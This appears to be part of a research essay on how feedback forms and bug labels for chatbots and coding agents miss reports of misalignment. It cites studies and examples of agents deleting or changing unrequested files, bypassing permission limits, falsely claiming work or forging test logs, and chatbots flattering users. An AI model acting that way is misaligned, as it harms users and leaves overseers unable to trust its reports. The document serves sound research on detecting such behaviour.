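Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied issues about Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*. They started with issues that were labelled "bug" and had been closed by 12 December 2025. They read these and removed duplicates, tests, obsolete problems and reports that weren't defects, such as user mistakes, then sorted the remaining 3,864 by cause and symptom. The last column of the table gives the share of the issues studied that they attributed to the AI's logic or behaviour.

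| Tool | All issues | Closed and labelled "bug" | Studied | AI logic or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 | 159 (6.8%) |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 | 43 (13.1%) |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 | 183 (15.4%) |

Behaviour reports could drop out at several points. The researchers considered only closed issues because they wanted enough discussion or confirmation of each defect. An issue about a tendency to ignore instructions could stay open much longer than one about a crash, which may have a clear fix.

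Filtering by the "bug" label may also have affected the tools differently. About 49% of Codex issues passed the first filter, compared with 24% for Claude Code and 8% for Gemini CLI. OpenAI's forms add the label automatically, which probably helps explain the high figure for Codex, if the forms already did so in 2025. The title of issue 26533 begins with "[MODEL]", which suggests Anthropic separates behaviour reports from ordinary bugs. If those reports get a different label, the filter would have removed them. Claude Code's low share in the last column fits this explanation, but its model may have behaved better, or the rest of its software may have had more faults.

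Zhang and colleagues also didn't count a model's wrong output or misunderstood instruction as a bug unless the tool consistently failed on prompts with the same meaning. They reasoned that such errors reflect the instability of the model's predictions. This is sensible for a study of software engineering, but a single unauthorised deletion can matter a great deal even if nobody can reproduce it. They also remarked that users rarely report these model errors, which is hard to judge from issues already labelled as bugs.

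Even so, some users' reports described misalignment. Of the 3,864 issues, 38 were about changes beyond what the user had asked for, 45 about actions the system claimed to have taken but hadn't, and 17 about inappropriate agreement or other unintended responses. These correspond roughly to overstepping, deception and sycophancy, and together make up 2.6% of the sample. The researchers created the three categories themselves by reading the issues. Another 151 issues were about status messages that didn't match what had happened, but many of these could be ordinary software faults.

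Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the bugs came from engineering problems, such as configuration and connections to other services, and not from the models' reasoning. That is a fair description of the issues they studied, but it doesn't show that most complaints about coding agents are about engineering, because the selection favoured those problems.

### Sorting issues by what they describe

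Al Hasan and Biswas didn't rely on the "bug" label. They collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code, and used three language models to pick out 789 that might describe safety failures. Human reviewers confirmed 547. An issue could go into several categories, which included:

- breaking the user's explicit instructions or constraints (221)
- destructive operations, such as deleting code (134)
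- bypassing permission limits (100)
- deception (86)
- fabrication (53)

"Deception" here means claiming without evidence to have done or investigated something, and "fabrication" requires forged evidence, such as a fake test log. The researchers used both terms for observable output and made no claim about the model's intent. Allowing several categories would help with complaints like issue 26533, where the user's form recorded only the ignored instructions.

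The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the issues collected, so reports of this kind were a small minority here too. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2.6% from Zhang and colleagues, because the two teams chose different repositories and used different inclusion standards. Still, the low share is a reason not to assume that the "bug" filter hid a huge number of misalignment reports. But many of the failures were serious, with Al Hasan and Biswas rating 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity.

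### Boundary violations that a form could list

Researchers have also defined categories for agents' actions without starting from user complaints. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark of about 7,400 coding tasks with 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Several of them are clearly overstepping:

- creating files that nobody requested
- modifying unrelated files
- deleting files when the task didn't require it
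- making unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages

Another category includes both reading files the task does not require and failing to read necessary ones. The rest include invalid code, excessive use of computing resources and failure to complete the task.

The benchmark detects most file changes by comparing the project before and after the agent's work. A language model checks the agent's log for environment changes and for reads of the wrong files. In code-writing tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unnecessary environment changes in 9.8% of cases and created unrequested files in 4.7%, but deleted no files that it should have kept. In file-management tasks, the open-source agent smolagents, running GPT-5, made unrequested deletions in 24% of cases. Both models date from 2025, so current agents may have quite different rates.

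These categories would make good presets because they describe particular actions in plain words. "Changed a file I didn't ask it to change" is easier to apply than "bad result", and two users with the same problem would be more likely to both choose it. The closest confirmed option on coding-agent forms, "Significant unwanted changes" in Claude Code's impact field, doesn't distinguish an extra file from a deleted one.

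Even if a form used these presets, users could report only what they noticed. Programmers usually keep their code in version control, software that records every change to a project's files, so they can check for unexpected edits and deletions. A package installed elsewhere on the computer is easier to miss, and reading a private file may leave no trace in the project. The benchmark can detect these actions because its judge reads the agent's log, but many users won't read the log after a task that seems to have gone well.

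None of the 11 categories covers false statements. If the agent that changed the configuration file had been working on one of the benchmark's tasks, the evaluation could have flagged the edit but not the false claim to have undone it. A form for coding agents would need a preset for false claims, such as the "said it did something it didn't do" option, and would need to let users select it together with the option for unwanted edits.

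## What counts by category can and cannot show

When a form has no preset for a kind of misalignment, complaints about it end up in the counts for other faults. A simple model helps show what a developer could still learn from those counts, and how much more they could learn by adding a preset.

### From a behaviour to a count

Suppose a form lets users choose one preset. The expected count of preset j over a week is:

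Cⱼ = Σₖ (Nₖ × sₖ × rₖ × qₖⱼ) + eⱼ

To use the formula, multiply the four terms in brackets for each behaviour k, including ordinary faults such as wrong dates, then add up the results and the stray clicks. The terms are:

- Nₖ, the number of cases of the behaviour that week
- sₖ, the noticing rate, which is the share of cases in which the user recognises that something is wrong
- rₖ, the chance that a user who notices files a report
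- qₖⱼ, the chance that the report lands on preset j
- eⱼ, the stray clicks, from people who pick the preset by accident, as a joke or to see what the form does

The student whose assistant falsely claimed to have checked 40 references probably won't complain, because she would have to look at the assistant's work to find out. If she does find out and complains, she is likely to choose "inaccurate", and she can't choose a deception preset because there isn't one.

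Statisticians have long used a similar model for misdiagnosed patients and survey answers recorded in the wrong category. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, describe the standard version, in which every case ends up in a category, though perhaps the wrong one. A model of chatbot feedback also needs the terms for noticing and reporting, because most cases may never reach the form.

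### Common behaviour or keen reporters?

The count depends on the product of the number of cases, the noticing rate and the reporting rate, so a change in the count alone doesn't show which of them changed. If reports of flattery triple, the model may be flattering people three times as often, but users may also have learned to recognise flattery from a news story about chatbots, or the company may have moved the thumbs buttons to a more visible place. The count can also stay the same when a new model flatters people three times as often, if the flattery is subtle enough that users notice only a third as large a share of it.

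Cities have this problem with reports of fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few fallen trees, or residents who rarely report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the reports if they throw away duplicates. Duplicates make it possible because the first report of a tree shows that it exists, and the speed at which more reports arrive shows how readily people in that area complain. By this measure, people in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems at three times the rate of people in Queens.

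Chatbot developers would struggle to copy this method. Many people can walk past the same tree, but usually only one person reads a private conversation, so there are no duplicate reports to count. Coding agents are a partial exception, since several colleagues may see an unwanted change to a shared project.

Liu and colleagues also found that residents reported hazardous problems at much higher rates than other problems. If chatbot users do the same, the counts will overstate how common alarming faults are relative to pleasant ones such as flattery.

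### Different mixtures, identical totals

Even if users noticed and reported every fault, the counts could still be ambiguous. In this invented example, a form has only two presets, and users divide their complaints between them like this:

| Behaviour | "Inaccurate" | "Style or tone" |
|---|---|---|
| Factual mistakes | 90% | 10% |
| Clumsy writing | 10% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a feedback form has two presets, one for factual mistakes and one for clumsy writing. In the first week, users complain about 1,000 factual mistakes and 1,000 cases of clumsy writing, and each preset gets 1,000 selections. In the second week, they complain about 500 of each and 1,000 cases of sycophancy. If the sycophancy complaints are split evenly between the two presets, each still gets 1,000 selections, even though sycophancy has gone from none of the complaints to half of them.

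The developer has to work out three unknown numbers from only two totals. The same problem arises whenever a form has fewer presets than there are behaviours to report. Users probably have more kinds of complaint than even Google Cloud's nine reasons.

A longer list of categories doesn't help distinguish two behaviours if users divide complaints about each in the same proportions. Suppose 80% of complaints about honest mistakes go under "inaccurate" and 20% under "Other", and complaints about deception divide the same way. If 300 complaints about deception replace 300 about honest mistakes, every count stays the same, however long the list is.

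Both problems follow from a general result in Garg, Wu and colleagues' *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), which is about estimating how common different classes are from the output of an imperfect classifier. Here, the imperfect classifiers are users choosing presets. Only one mixture of behaviours can produce the given totals if the behaviours' patterns are linearly independent, meaning no pattern is a combination of the others. Otherwise, different mixtures can produce the same totals, as in the table, where the pattern for sycophancy is exactly the average of the other two.

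Category counts are nearly as uninformative when users file complaints about deception and honest mistakes in almost the same way as when they file them identically. Suppose 82% of deception complaints go under "inaccurate", compared with 80% of complaints about honest mistakes. Out of 10,000 complaints, "inaccurate" would be expected to get 8,000 if all were about mistakes and 8,200 if all were about deception. Chance typically moves the count by about 40, which is enough to change the estimated share of deception by 20 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of similar instability when researchers correct the scores of a language model that can barely tell good answers from bad ones.

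### Finding out what users meant

These examples assume that the developer knows how users divide their complaints, but the developer can't learn that from the counts either. With six categories, the model that Swartz and colleagues describe has 35 unknown quantities, while the counts give only five independent proportions. With two categories, an observed split of 60 to 40 could come from any true split, including one in which every case belongs to the same category.

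The developer therefore needs information from outside the counts. For example, someone could read a random sample of the reported conversations, decide what went wrong in each and compare that judgment with the preset the user chose. Health researchers do something similar in places without medical death certificates, where they ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms. King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods With Multiple Causes of Death*, estimate the causes of these deaths using deaths at a medical facility, for which they have both the symptoms and the cause.

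This approach depends on the readers judging correctly. Swartz and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier may not exist or may cost too much, and even a careful reader can't always tell a lie from a mistake. The results can also go out of date when the model changes. Users might file gushing praise under "style or tone", but if the next model calmly abandons its opinions instead, as in the example of the novelist's slow opening, they may switch to "Other".

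### A missing category in practice

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how badly a list can sort faults it has no category for. It studies a language model that judged test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The agent was supposed to place an order only after the customer had clearly confirmed it. Ordering without that confirmation would be overstepping, but none of the three scored qualities covers it.

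The judge wrote notes on 125 of 220 conversations. In 114 of those notes, it described a problem with the confirmation step or the contents of the cart, and it filed 113 of these under brand voice. Only one of the 125 notes was about tone. A manager who saw just the category totals would have thought the agent was mainly failing to sound like the brand.

Zhang, Wang and Lei sorted the notes with a keyword search and studied only one agent, and people may choose categories differently from a language model. But the judge had described these faults in its notes, so the information was lost when it chose a category. Better categories alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the automatic check that passed or failed each conversation didn't use the judge's scores. A preset for sycophancy would also be useless if nobody at the company looked at its count.

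In *Sorting Things Out*, a book about the social consequences of classification, Bowker and Star (1999) treat this kind of loss as unavoidable. They write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" and that classifications are ordinarily invisible. Someone who sees a flat line for "inaccurate" on a chart may never learn that the form had no option for flattery.

"Other" doesn't solve the problem, because its count shows only how many complaints fit none of the named categories. Star recalls that most children in the neighbourhood where she grew up described themselves as Italian, French or Portuguese. When she said she was half-Jewish, with Scottish and English ancestry, some asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

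### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot gives a million sycophantic responses a week. Users notice 5% of them (50,000) and report 2% of those (1,000). The form has no preset for sycophancy, so users file 400 of the reports under "inaccurate" and the rest elsewhere. Users select "inaccurate" 200,000 times a week, and that count normally varies by 2%, or 4,000.

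Then sycophancy triples in a new version of the model. The 400 sycophancy reports under "inaccurate" become 1,200, but the category's total rises by only 0.4%, far too little to stand out. Sycophancy would have to increase elevenfold before the extra reports matched the normal variation.

Suppose the form had a sycophancy preset that received half of the reports plus 100 stray clicks. For simplicity, stray clicks include selections by people who had a different complaint and misread the label. The preset's count would rise from 600 to 1,600. The table also shows what happens with many more stray clicks and with users who notice nothing.

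| Preset | Before | After sycophancy triples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate", with no sycophancy preset | 200,000 | 200,800 | +0.4% |
| Sycophancy, 100 stray clicks | 600 | 1,600 | +167% |
| Sycophancy, 5,000 stray clicks | 5,500 | 6,500 | +18% |
| Sycophancy, 100 stray clicks, nobody notices | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A developer could have a better chance of detecting the extra 800 complaints by randomly assigning users to the old or new model over the same period. News, holidays and outages would affect both groups equally, so much of the weekly variation would cancel out. After enough weeks, the rise might become clear. But the developer would know only that the new model got slightly more complaints about inaccuracy, and would probably start by checking its factual accuracy.

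### Stray clicks

A hundred stray clicks may be too low an estimate. If users submit 500,000 forms a week, that would mean they pick the sycophancy preset by mistake on only one form in 5,000. People make mistakes more often than that on much simpler questions. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, looked at Americans who answered the same election survey in 2010 and 2012. Of those who said in 2010 that they were citizens, 0.1% said in 2012 that they were not. At that rate, the sycophancy preset would get 500 stray clicks, and its count would double from 1,000 to 2,000 instead of nearly tripling.

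Errors this small hardly affect a common answer but can distort a rare one. Ansolabehere and colleagues imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box, about 19 of them are counted as non-citizens, and with 70% turnout, about 13 of them will have voted. The survey then seems to show non-citizens voting even if none did. The researchers think such errors fully explain an earlier study's finding that some non-citizens vote in US elections.

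The error rate can be higher still. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) discusses a US study in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, or 0.8%, reported a virgin pregnancy. At that rate, 500,000 forms a week would include 4,000 with a stray click on the sycophancy preset, so the 5,000 in the table isn't absurd.

With 5,000 stray clicks, only 9% of the selections are genuine before the new model arrives, so the count is 11 times the number of real sycophancy reports. The 18% rise is still informative if the number of stray clicks stays steady. But if an outage makes people submit 20% more forms in a week when sycophancy hasn't changed, the stray clicks rise to 6,000 and the total to 6,500, the same total as if sycophancy had tripled.

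Dividing the count by the number of forms submitted would help tell the two explanations apart. The outage would leave the preset's share of all forms almost unchanged, while a tripling of sycophancy would raise it by about 18%.

### When nobody notices

If the developer knew all the rates in the example, it could work back from the count to how often the behaviour occurred. Subtracting 100 stray clicks from 600 leaves 500 genuine selections. Dividing 500 by the chance of choosing the preset (50%), the reporting rate (2%) and the noticing rate (5%) gives the original million responses.

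Epidemiologists use a similar correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It uses the share of sick people who test positive and the share of healthy people who test negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on this method to correct the scores language models give when grading other models' answers.

The correction fails if nobody notices the behaviour, because there are no genuine reports to scale up. Zhang, Wang and Lei ran into this problem with the coffee agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check failed none, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give an estimate above zero, however many defects there are.

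If users hardly ever select the sycophancy preset, the model may therefore rarely flatter people, or it may flatter them so well that they don't notice. The 5% noticing rate in the example is made up, and developers can only get a real one by studying users. Until they do, a low count is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

### When the list changes

Suppose the company adds the sycophancy preset in June. Its count rises from zero to 600 in the first week, although the model is the same as in May. Some of these reports would previously have gone under "inaccurate" or "style", so those counts fall a little. Others may come from users who would not have sent a report without a suitable option. The difference between the May and June counts would mostly reflect the change in the form.

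US death statistics changed much more in 1999, when the country adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by classifying the same deaths, about 1.85 million from 1996, under both the old and new editions, so any differences came from the classification alone. Under the new edition, deaths attributed to pneumonia fell by 30%, because its rules more often treated pneumonia as the result of another illness. Deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease rose by 55%, and nearly all of the added deaths had previously been classified as presenile dementia.

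Complaint forms can produce equally large changes in counts. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Monthly Complaint Report* (2017), student loan complaints rose from 773 a month in early 2016 to 3,284 a year later. The bureau had started accepting complaints about federal student loan servicing in late February 2016, and it attributed part of the increase to this. It had also taken action against a large loan company in the same period, which may have prompted more people to complain. The totals don't show how much each event contributed.

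A chatbot company could measure a break in its counts by showing the old list to a random half of users and the new list to the other half for a few weeks. The ratio between the two groups' counts for each preset would help connect the old series with the new one, but it may not stay accurate for long. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the 55% increase for Alzheimer's disease, based on deaths in 1996, could have been as high as 80% or 90% by 1999, because doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more death certificates.

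Even if a chatbot developer published category counts, outsiders would have trouble telling a change in the chatbot from a change in its feedback form unless they also had a dated list of the categories. The CFPB publishes its full list of complaint categories with a starting date, as in *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023). Its *Release notes* record changes to the list, such as the removal of "Repaying your loan" from the student loan options and the addition of "Dealing with my lender or servicer". The *Consumer Complaint Database* keeps each complaint under the options the consumer originally chose, and the bureau warns there that the complaints aren't a statistical sample of people's experiences.

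A company might also lose a useful data series by simplifying its feedback form. The sycophancy preset, with 600 selections a week against 200,000 for "inaccurate", would look like an obvious one to remove, even though it is the only count in the example that clearly shows the change. A company that wants to track misalignment would need to keep presets like this one, as Frik and colleagues advise for rare presets about harm and bias.

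## How the list of options changes what people report

Adding a preset option can change how many reports each category gets, even if the chatbot behaves as before. Survey researchers have studied this kind of effect for decades by asking one group an open question and giving another a list of answers.

### Open questions and fixed lists

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews many such experiments, including several that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979. In the first of these, interviewers asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, while the other picked one of five options on a card. The researchers then sorted the open answers into categories, some of which roughly matched the options on the card.

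| Answer | Chosen from the card | Given in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment (open answers: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement (open answers: promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
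| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers were not among the five options on the card, but only about 1% of people who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

Many people whose own answer was missing probably took the closest option. Someone who would have said "a job I enjoy" could easily settle for "a feeling of accomplishment". This explains the result for advancement less well, because few people would confuse promotion with pleasant work. The card may have reminded people that they cared about advancement when they wouldn't have mentioned it themselves.

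Both effects could occur on a thumbs-down form. If flattery isn't on the list, some users will choose the closest preset, which inflates that preset's count. Adding flattery to the list will remind some users that it bothered them.

High income and job security got almost the same share with or without the card, perhaps because people think of them without help. Likewise, the form may affect how often users report flattery more than how often they report wrong dates and other plain mistakes.

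A second example comes from Intropsych, an online psychology textbook that cites Schuman and Presser's book. When people chose from a list of the most important things to prepare children for life, 61.5% picked "To think for themselves". When they had to come up with their own answer, only 4.6% mentioned it. The open-ended question understated how many people value independent thinking, and a form with no sycophancy preset could similarly understate how many users mind being flattered.

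To check whether the list of job preferences was just badly chosen, Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new options still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares for the five categories common to both versions of the question still differed. A chatbot company that turns the most common complaints in a few thousand comments into presets should therefore get a better list, but many complaints will probably still not fit it.

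### How much "Other" helps

One possible remedy for an incomplete list is an "Other" option. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* describes an experiment with a similar option, from a poll after the 2008 US presidential election. Interviewers asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people heard five options and could volunteer a different one, while others were given no options.

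The economy was one of the five, and 58% of the people who heard the list chose it, compared with 35% of those who answered without the list. The difference was even bigger for answers that weren't among the five, which made up 43% of the open answers but just 8% of the answers from people who had heard the list. Letting people name something else after hearing the list produced less than a fifth as many unlisted answers as the open question did.

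A visible "Other" on a chatbot form might do better, because users don't have to think of going outside the list. Kalton and Schuman report that many more people give a neutral opinion when interviewers offer it as an option than when people have to volunteer it. But unlike a neutral opinion, "Other" is useful only if the user also types an explanation, and choosing a preset that nearly fits takes less work.

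### Which answers are more accurate?

Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open question does, according to Kalton and Schuman. A review on Rosenfeld Media's website of Schuman and Presser's book quotes them as finding no "strong support for the superiority of open questions". They still thought it would be a serious mistake to stop using open questions altogether.

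Researchers can show that two versions of the question produce different answers, but they usually can't show which version is right, partly because nobody can look up what a person truly values in a job. Developers can check some complaints more directly. If a user reports that an agent deleted the wrong file, a developer can check the record of what it did. Whether a chatbot's praise was excessive is more a matter of opinion, but the reviewer can at least read the praise.

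The format can also affect comparisons between groups. In the first job experiment, men who saw the card were more likely than women to choose pay or advancement, but this difference didn't appear in the open answers. A company might similarly conclude that students complain about inaccuracy more than lawyers do, when the groups only differ in which preset they choose for complaints the list doesn't cover.

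### What carries over to a complaint form

People who open a thumbs-down form have usually already decided that something is wrong. A novelist who has just seen a chatbot withdraw its criticism of her first chapter knows what she wants to report, so a list of options may sway her less than it would someone answering an unexpected survey question about jobs.

In another way, the effect could be larger on a feedback form. An interviewer waits for an answer, so people who don't find their option mostly choose a different one. The novelist can close the form without choosing anything, and then her complaint isn't counted at all.

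Pew Research Center notes that survey takers skip open questions more often than questions with fixed options, both online and by phone. Tapping an option is much easier than thinking of an answer and typing it on a small screen. If a feedback form had only a text box, users could describe manipulation however they liked, but fewer of them would submit any description at all.

A list can also help people remember things. Researchers who study reading habits show people a list of newspapers and ask which ones they looked at. Kalton and Schuman explain that people report more with such help, although some of the extra reports may be mistakes about when something happened. Suppose a man opens a chatbot's feedback form to complain about a wrong date and notices the preset "Agreed with me too easily". It reminds him that the chatbot dropped a sensible objection to his plan earlier in the conversation,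 so he also ticks that preset, making a genuine report that he would not have made without it.

But people also choose options that mean little to them. In another of Schuman and Presser's studies, interviewers asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of people gave an opinion. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. A new misalignment preset would probably attract some complaints from people who are annoyed but unsure why. Based on the survey result, an easy remedy may be to add a preset such as "Something seemed wrong, but I'm not sure what".

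### Who clicks and who writes

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people who had used ChatGPT. They recruited participants through social media, online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29.0% had written a comment in the text box that opened afterwards, which is fewer than two in five of those who had clicked a button.

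Users also wrote comments less regularly than they clicked the thumbs. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, while 26% of those who had written a comment wrote one that often. People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write comments. A company that relied on comments to learn about flattery or deception would therefore hear from a small and relatively expert group of users, and presets may be the only practical way to learn anything specific from the rest.

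Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. Respondents could pick several motives from a list and then had to name the main one. A motive scored one point each time someone picked it, and two more if that person named it as the main one.

| Motive for writing a comment | Points |
|---|---|
| Contribute to AI development | 159 |
| Give feedback about a particular use | 94 |
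| Report a technical issue or bug | 74 |
| Suggest features or improvements | 73 |
| Express social or ethical concerns | 32 |
| Other | 15 |

Social or ethical concern was the least common motive on the list, apart from "Other". Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features helped produce this result by steering users towards comments about performance.

That is plausible given the experiments on lists, but their survey can't show it, because everyone in it had used the same product and there was no group with a different form to compare. ChatGPT may simply have made factual mistakes more often than it did anything users found unethical. The respondents were also early adopters with an unusual interest in the technology, and about a fifth worked or had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. Such people may care more about performance, whatever form they see.

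The form fits the theory poorly because its text box and "helpful, honest, and harmless" checkboxes gave users an obvious way to report a harmful or dishonest answer. If the form did discourage ethical complaints, the cause was something other than a missing option.

The list of motives could have influenced the answers too. It had one option about social or ethical concerns and four about development, bugs, features and particular uses. "Contribute to AI development" describes a reason for giving feedback rather than a type of complaint, so someone who reported a racist answer could truthfully choose it as their main motive.

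Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked an open question about what kind of feedback would be most useful for improving ChatGPT. Technical problems and performance were the most common themes. Fewer people mentioned accuracy and truthfulness, and fewer still mentioned social and ethical concerns. The focus on performance therefore didn't come only from the list of motives, but the feedback form could still have caused it, because everyone who answered had used the form.

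OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning users one of several forms after a thumbs-down and comparing what they reported. Since the groups would be using the same chatbot, any large difference would come from the form.

Even a reliable result about social and ethical concerns wouldn't settle the question of misalignment. The office manager whose agent cancelled a job interview would probably think of her complaint as a technical issue. The student whose assistant checked six references but claimed to have checked 40 might do the same. The 74 points for bugs could therefore include some reports of deception and overstepping.

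### Seven categories and 511 bad responses

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 107 people to look back through a month of their ChatGPT history and submit conversations with at least one response that had dissatisfied them. The researchers were interested in practical uses, such as translation, writing emails and programming. Participants marked 511 responses, chose one or more of seven categories for each, rated how dissatisfied they were and explained the problem in their own words. They could also describe a problem that wasn't on the list.

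The researchers then removed unsuitable cases, such as conversations that people barely remembered or had started for fun. That left 377 responses from 94 people. The table shows how often people chose each category and their average dissatisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Category | Times chosen | Share | Average dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't reflect the user's intent, instruction or context | 168 | 32.2% | 5.6 |
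| Too general, unoriginal or lacking diversity | 107 | 20.5% | 5.1 |
| Disappointing format, including tone and attitude | 106 | 20.3% | 6.1 |
| False, inaccurate or inconsistent | 83 | 15.9% | 6.5 |
| Reasoning difficult to understand | 27 | 5.2% | 4.8 |
| Refused to answer | 27 | 5.2% | 6.4 |
| Unlawful, unethical, harmful or biased | 4 | 0.8% | 6.3 |

Kim and colleagues based these categories on research rather than a product team's needs. They read 59 papers on the limitations of language models, listed 19 specific complaints and grouped them under the seven headings. One complaint was sycophancy, which they described as ChatGPT "excessively" conforming to the user.

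The study lists sycophancy under two headings, accuracy and format. Both make sense, because a chatbot that drops a correct answer when the user disagrees becomes inaccurate, and one that calls every idea brilliant has an annoying attitude. But participants chose from the seven headings, not the 19 specific complaints, so the counts can't show how many of the 83 accuracy complaints and 106 format complaints were about sycophancy. This is a small, real example of the problem with the invented form, where sycophancy complaints split evenly between "inaccurate" and "style or tone".

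The other behaviours also fit under existing headings. A false claim to have checked 40 references is inaccurate. Emotional pressure to keep a subscription could go under unethical or harmful content. An agent that cancels an interview to free up a meeting slot has failed to reflect the user's intent, so the complaint would go in the largest category on the list, which also covers misunderstood questions. Users could therefore report all four kinds of misalignment under the seven headings, but the category chosen would not show which kind they meant, or that they meant misalignment at all.

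People chose the unethical or harmful category only four times. Such responses may have been rare, people may not have recognised them, or people may not have been looking for that kind of problem in their work conversations. The study covered practical conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that could draft emails but didn't send them, so it provides little evidence about companion chatbots or agents.

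People often had more than one complaint about a response. They made 522 selections across the 377 responses, so a form that accepted only one choice per response would have lost at least 145 of them. Complaints about ethics or unclear reasoning came with a complaint about misunderstood intent more than half the time, and a single-choice form might easily have left the rarer complaint unrecorded.

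Kim and colleagues read every explanation and corrected some of the choices. They moved 14 "other" answers to one of the seven headings because the explanation fitted it, and in another 11 cases they decided that the person had picked the wrong heading. These numbers are small compared with 522 selections, but the participants were paid for careful answers and had read a description of each category. An annoyed chatbot user may spend only two seconds on the list.

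The corrections also show how a new kind of complaint could disappear after a user reports it. The published counts have no row for "Other", so readers can't tell whether any complaints fitted none of the headings. Sorting a vague comment under "format" is reasonable if it is about length or layout, but if it is about a chatbot that keeps taking the user's side, adding a heading may be better.

### Testing the presets on eBay users

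Frik and colleagues tested the wording of a prototype thumbs-down form with 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70. The participants thought aloud as they used the form to report an imagined problem. The researchers then showed them other versions of the wording.

eBay paid for the research and employed two of the paper's four authors, but the other two ran the tests, partly to reduce bias. Thirteen people are enough to reveal that a label is confusing, though not what share of all users it would confuse. And because the researchers described the problem to the participants in advance, the test couldn't show whether people would have noticed it.

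Most participants understood most of the presets, but some caused trouble:

- Some people couldn't see how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to eBay's AI features.
- People who had read about a different problem struggled to imagine when they would need "Legal or copyright issue" or "Privacy issue".
- "Harmful or unsafe" didn't stand on its own, since people who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate".
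- Several people found "Not what I was looking for" vague and preferred specific alternatives such as "Left out important info".

Three of these were about serious but unfamiliar problems. Presets for manipulation and sycophancy could cause similar confusion, since a user who has never caught a chatbot doing either may not know what the preset is for. An example beside the label could help, such as "Flattery: praised a bad idea or dropped a fair criticism".

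The most promising result for deception was that many participants found "misleading" clearer and more important than "Inaccurate or unrealistic", a preset in the main version of the form, especially for features that didn't produce images. This is probably partly because the preset had to cover both text and pictures. "Unrealistic" makes sense for a generated photo of a jacket with three sleeves, but it is an odd complaint about a product description.

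A "Misleading" option would also suit the man who bought a used car after an assistant gave him a true but incomplete answer. People like him could use it to report a false impression when they can't point to a false statement.

Specific wording can make an option more popular as well as clearer. In 2002, Pew asked people whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism", which is only one part of foreign policy, 52% chose it. Similarly, "Tried to make me feel guilty" might attract more reports than "Inappropriate or harmful", although it covers far fewer situations. A developer would need to be careful when comparing the two counts.

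Nearly all of the eBay participants preferred short presets, such as "Technical problem", to conversational ones, such as "There was a technical problem". They found the longer versions harder to read and to tell apart. This is a problem for "Told me what I wanted to hear", which is clear but long. "Too agreeable" is shorter, but some users might think it means polite. "Just agreed with me" is perhaps a reasonable compromise, and a developer could test all three in an afternoon.

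### The case against more presets

Even if all this is true, adding more presets could do more harm than good. Each one takes time to read, and a long list could make people give up. Categories also overlap more as their number grows, and the eBay participants already had difficulty separating bias, offensiveness and harm.

Frik and colleagues' advice to offer six to eight presets fits their test, in which participants saw eight and mostly thought that number was reasonable. Pew advises pollsters to offer only four or five options in most cases, but this is partly because people in telephone surveys have to remember them. Pew's question about religion has 12 categories and causes few problems, because people only have to wait for their own. A user who knows exactly what went wrong can scan a form in much the same way, but one who is only vaguely dissatisfied has to weigh every preset.

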